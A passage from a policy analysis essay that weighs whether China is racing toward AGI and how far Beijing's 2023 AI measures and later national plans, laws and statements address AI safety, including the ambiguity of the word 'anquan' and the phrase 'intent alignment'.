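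**Computing power.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million, but it argues that the total matters less than whether China can concentrate enough of them. The national government has since moved slightly in that direction. Its 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, promises to study the case for very large computing clusters, and DigiChina sees the plan as restoring central control over where data centres go. But the plan favours building and running them on market terms, which is very different from taking them over. This is also the weakest of the three tests, because the American government hasn't seized Microsoft's or Google's data centres either, yet Chan believes that the United States is racing.

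Chan noted that leading Chinese laboratories were still releasing open versions of their most powerful models in February. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in mid-2026, the laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models, and Xi again praised open source. But Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) warned that this might change, because the government was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced models.

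Chan wrote that a sudden change on these indicators would deserve attention. Export restrictions could be such a change if they stopped companies from publishing their models, because people abroad can download published models. Restrictions on only direct sales to foreign customers would matter much less for this test.

Together, the tests still counted against an all-out race in mid-2026, though a little less clearly than in February. The Wire China similarly reports no sign of a Manhattan-type project for AGI. Chan went further in April, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to strengthen many industries and services (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). This is a fair description of their priorities, but it is too strong as a statement about all their goals, because the national government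 had put general AI on its research agenda a month earlier.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan covers 2026 to 2030, and its first paragraph says that its purpose is to set out the state's strategic intentions. That makes it much better evidence of what the national government wants than any city policy. In a passage on AI models and algorithms, it calls for exploring development paths for general AI. The wording is very close to that of Beijing's measure 11, as Jamestown quotes it:

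| Document | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing measures (2023) | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | explore new paths to general AI |
| 15th Five-Year Plan (2026) | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | explore development paths for general AI |

The national plan also resembles Beijing's measures in the research it supports. In measure 11, the Beijing Municipal Government named three research paths, which were agents, embodied intelligence and brain-inspired intelligence. The national plan encourages the first two in the same sentence as general AI, and elsewhere it calls for a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" (类脑通用智能系统).

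National planners may have copied Beijing's city government, but "explore" and "path" are standard words in Chinese planning documents, and the same scientists could have advised both governments. It is safer to conclude only that an idea in the city's 2023 policy was also national policy by 2026.

The new plan goes further than earlier national mentions of general AI. The 2017 plan applied the term to a topic in mathematical theory, and in 2023 the Politburo only asked officials to attach importance to general AI. The new plan tasks researchers with finding a way to develop it. The plan's next sentence uses a separate term, 通用大模型, for general-purpose large models, so the drafters could have used that term if they meant only such models.

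Still, the five-year plan's clause on general AI is short, and its verb, "explore", is weak. The plan also proposes to "explore" spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren. The clause has no budget or deadline, and none of the plan's 20 main indicators measures progress towards general AI. Applications get far more space, including a whole chapter on using AI across the economy and government, which aims to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). A government racing to AGI would probably have given it more than one clause. If the government wanted to hide the effort, it would have had little reason to mention general AI at all.

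## What the measures show about official attention to AI safety

A government can supervise chatbots closely without believing that AGI is near, so whether Chinese officials pay attention to AI safety is a separate question. Beijing's city government devoted four of its 21 measures to supervision and another to evaluating models, so the claim that Chinese officials ignore AI safety is false if taken literally. The claim is harder to dismiss if "AI safety" means preventing the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, often called "frontier risks" by researchers, such as escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon.

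The introduction to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with two members of Concordia AI, calls AI safety and governance "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Concordia, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, has treated local policies like Beijing's as a sign of rising official interest. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) brought this reading to a wider audience. According to the article, some local governments want research on aligning AGI with human intentions, and Beijing wants benchmarks for the safety of AI systems.

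### Evaluation, data and ethics

The point about benchmarks fits the city's overall policy better than it fits measure 9, whose English wording doesn't mention tests for harm. The draft companion plan from the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission is clearer, since its third task covers research on making AI systems stable, fair, safe and easier to interpret, along with benchmarks for how far people can trust a model. The independent evaluators that Heide found in the Chinese documents would be useful for safety testing if they chose to do it.

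Measure 18 is weaker evidence of attention to AI safety. Its trial of lighter supervision may be sensible policy, but it isn't a safeguard. In the same measure, the city says it will support companies using "secure and dependable" tools, but Chinese technology policy often uses such phrases for suppliers that the state trusts, many of them domestic. Measure 20, on network security and personal data, protects people whose records might end up in a training set and has little to do with what a very capable model might do.

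Measure 21 concerns ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project and can object to it. Under a stronger version in the draft companion plan, experts would recheck the committee's verdict on high-risk AI research. National rules issued later in 2023 require such a recheck for several kinds of AI work, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where health or safety is at risk. Ethics review is the part of the city's policy best suited to frontier risks, because it can happen before there is a product. But nothing in the city's English text suggests that the drafters had those risks in mind.

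### What an assessment and a filing require

Measure 19 has the strongest legal basis, since security assessments and algorithm filing are national procedures. Heide reports that "social mobilisation capabilities" trigger an assessment. The full phrase in the draft companion plan is "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (舆论属性或社会动员能力), which national regulators had been using for internet services since 2018. It covers forums, chat groups, livestreams and other services through which people can spread information or organise. So a service needs an assessment because of its influence on the public, regardless of whether its model can do dangerous things.

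Under the 2018 rules, a company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. The assessor checks whether the company verifies users' identities, keeps logs, stops illegal content from spreading, protects personal information and handles complaints. The company fixes any problems and sends a report to the internet regulator and the police. Filing is simpler. Under rules from 2022, the company enters its name, the type of service, the field of use and the type of algorithm in a national online system, and attaches a report assessing its own algorithm.

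The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) extend both duties to public chatbots. The regulator approved these rules on 23 May 2023, a week before the city published its policy, and issued them in July with six other national bodies. Article 2 of the Chinese text exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without going through either procedure. This is a large gap for anyone worried about loss of control, which could happen before a model is released.

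According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a national standard from February 2024 requires a company to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, and 96 percent of them must comply with the content rules. The standard also mentions "long-term" risks, including deception, self-replication and the use of AI in cyberattacks or in making biological or chemical weapons, but it contains no concrete measures against them.

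Still, Concordia notes that Chinese rules impose compliance costs that companies in most other countries don't face. At least 117 generative AI products had registered by March 2024, and the first three on the list, from Baidu, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, all came from Beijing. The city's offer to help with the paperwork was therefore useful to some of its most important companies.

Merits & Tree (2023), a Chinese law firm that advises such companies, read the policy in much the same way. In its monthly AI digest, the firm told clients to watch data and privacy, algorithm assessment and filing, and ethics review in the measures and the companion plan. It observed that the city put the growth of the industry first even in the provisions on preventing risk. The firm mentioned no legal duty concerning loss of control or mass harm, and it had no reason to play one down, since its clients would have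 had to meet it.

### Where "intent alignment" appears

The best evidence that the city was thinking about advanced AI is the phrase 人类意图对齐, literally "alignment with human intent", which Heide found in the Chinese documents. Heide calls such alignment a critical pillar of safety research at some leading AI companies.

The source of the phrase is less certain than its meaning. Heide's post covers both the Beijing measures and a partnership plan for the general AI industry, and Heide attributes the phrase to the city government without naming the document. The phrase is not in the Beijing Municipal Government's English version of the measures, nor in any of the 21 Chinese headings that Merits & Tree reproduces. It is not in the draft companion plan either, where the only mention of "alignment" is 语义对齐 ("semantic alignment"), an engineering term for matching different kinds of data by meaning,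 such as a picture and its caption.

If the phrase "intent alignment" appears in the measures, it is most likely in measure 7, on large-model research. The English version of that measure refers to methods for tuning models, and intent alignment is one such method. The city would then have listed it as a research technique, not as part of supervision.

Intent alignment also makes a chatbot useful. After its main training, a model continues whatever text it receives, and may answer a question with more questions. OpenAI turned such a model into ChatGPT largely by having people rate its answers and then training it to produce the kind they preferred. The city had promised in February 2023 to support a rival to ChatGPT, and any developer of one would have needed this technique whether or not anyone was worried about safety. The phrase shows that the drafters knew about alignment and wanted more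 work on it, but not that they feared a model with goals of its own.

It is also unclear whose intentions would count, since the same alignment technique can make a model obey its user, its developer or a censor. The Jamestown Foundation argues that developing AGI would let the Communist Party "bind AGI models to Party-state governance", including in how developers align them. That is a reasonable worry about Chinese AI in general, and the content rules already push models in that direction. But the phrase Heide found refers to human intent, not Party values, so it is poor evidence for Jamestown's point.

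### One word for safety and security

Readers can disagree about whether a Chinese policy concerns AI safety, partly because the word anquan (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers usually distinguish AI safety, preventing harm from AI systems, from AI security, protecting those systems from attack. Chinese officials use anquan for both, and also for the security of data, online content and the state. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, told Sixth Tone that it is sometimes unclear which meaning applies in a policy document.

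The Chinese word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security". On 30 May 2023, the day the city published its policy, Xi Jinping chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission that called for better governance of 网络数据人工智能安全, the anquan of networks, data and AI. Heide quotes this as a call for "a raised level of AI safety governance" and says that the city's sections on ethics and safety foreshadowed it. But "security" is at least as natural a translation, because the call came from the National Security Commission and lists networks and data before AI. The choice affects how readers understand the call, since "safety" alone will make them think of the research field, while "security" alone may make them think of censorship and hackers.

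The city's English translation of the measures uses "security" and never "safety", though it does refer to "risk prevention". The translation can't settle what the drafters meant, but the specific harms in measures 19 and 20 support "security", since they mostly concern unlawful content, weak networks and leaked data. Where the sense is unclear, Concordia AI writes "safety/security", which is clumsy but leaves both meanings open.

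Ding doesn't think the two senses have to conflict. He thinks work on AI security can be a building block for dealing with more advanced systems, and that regulators could one day use the algorithm registry to control AGI. Concordia made a similar argument in October 2023, in a summary reprinted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. It called China's registry and reviews powerful tools that were "currently not used to mitigate frontier AI risks" but could be in future. That potential is a good reason to take the system seriously, but Concordia, which is sympathetic to Chinese efforts, was also conceding that in 2023 the system wasn't being used for what frontier safety researchers care about most.

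Other local governments soon went further than Beijing. *AI Safety in China #5*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter, covers later policies from Shanghai and Guangdong, one of which calls for early warning of risks and catastrophes from AGI. Local officials could evidently include such language in an industrial policy when they wanted to, but the English version of Beijing's measures has nothing like it. The measures are therefore good evidence that Beijing officials paid attention to AI risks in 2023, but weak evidence that they were considering loss of control.

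### What national bodies have done since

Later national statements answer the claim more directly, but they are evidence about the national government at the time it made them and can't show what the city's drafters had in mind in May 2023.

National officials were talking about human control of AI within months of the measures. In November 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety, where a vice-minister of science stressed keeping AI under human control. Premier Li Qiang spoke in January 2024 of "red lines" that AI must not cross. Funding and binding rules came more slowly. Concordia found in May 2024 that China had issued no new binding rules on frontier AI in the previous six months. The national science foundation had just invited its first proposals for projects on aligning models with human values, in a programme worth only 3 million yuan (about $400,000).

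In February 2025, around the time of the AI summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the country's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its Chinese name puts development before anquan (safety or security). The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It has given foreign governments and researchers a Chinese body to talk to about frontier risks, but it isn't a regulator and can't stop a company from releasing a model.

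That October, China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the article commits the state to improving ethics guidelines and strengthening risk monitoring, evaluation and "safety/security oversight". It is in a chapter on what the state will support, alongside promises of data and computing power. The article gives officials a mandate to act but doesn't set a test that a model must pass.

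The 15th Five-Year Plan, which includes general AI on its research agenda, builds on proposals that the Party's Central Committee adopted in the same month. The committee called for better laws, policies, application rules and ethical guidelines to govern AI. It also listed AI with biology, nuclear technology and space among the emerging fields where the state should strengthen its capacity to protect national security. Listing AI with these fields suggests that the leadership considers it potentially very dangerous. But the committee didn't say whether the danger lies in foreign rivals, in misuse or in the technology itself, and the word anquan, which means both safety and security, could cover all three.

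*AI Policy in China* (Ng, 2024) divides the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary measures. Chinese leaders' statements about human control are at the non-binding end of this range, since they don't oblige companies to do anything. According to Concordia AI, Li presented his "red lines" as a way to avoid existential risks. In an interview during the annual Two Sessions political meetings in 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that ensuring AI safety includes keeping AI under human control, making it easier to interpret and predict, and assessing its risks. Because Li and Wang were speaking for the national government, it is hard to maintain that human control is absent from official Chinese discussion.
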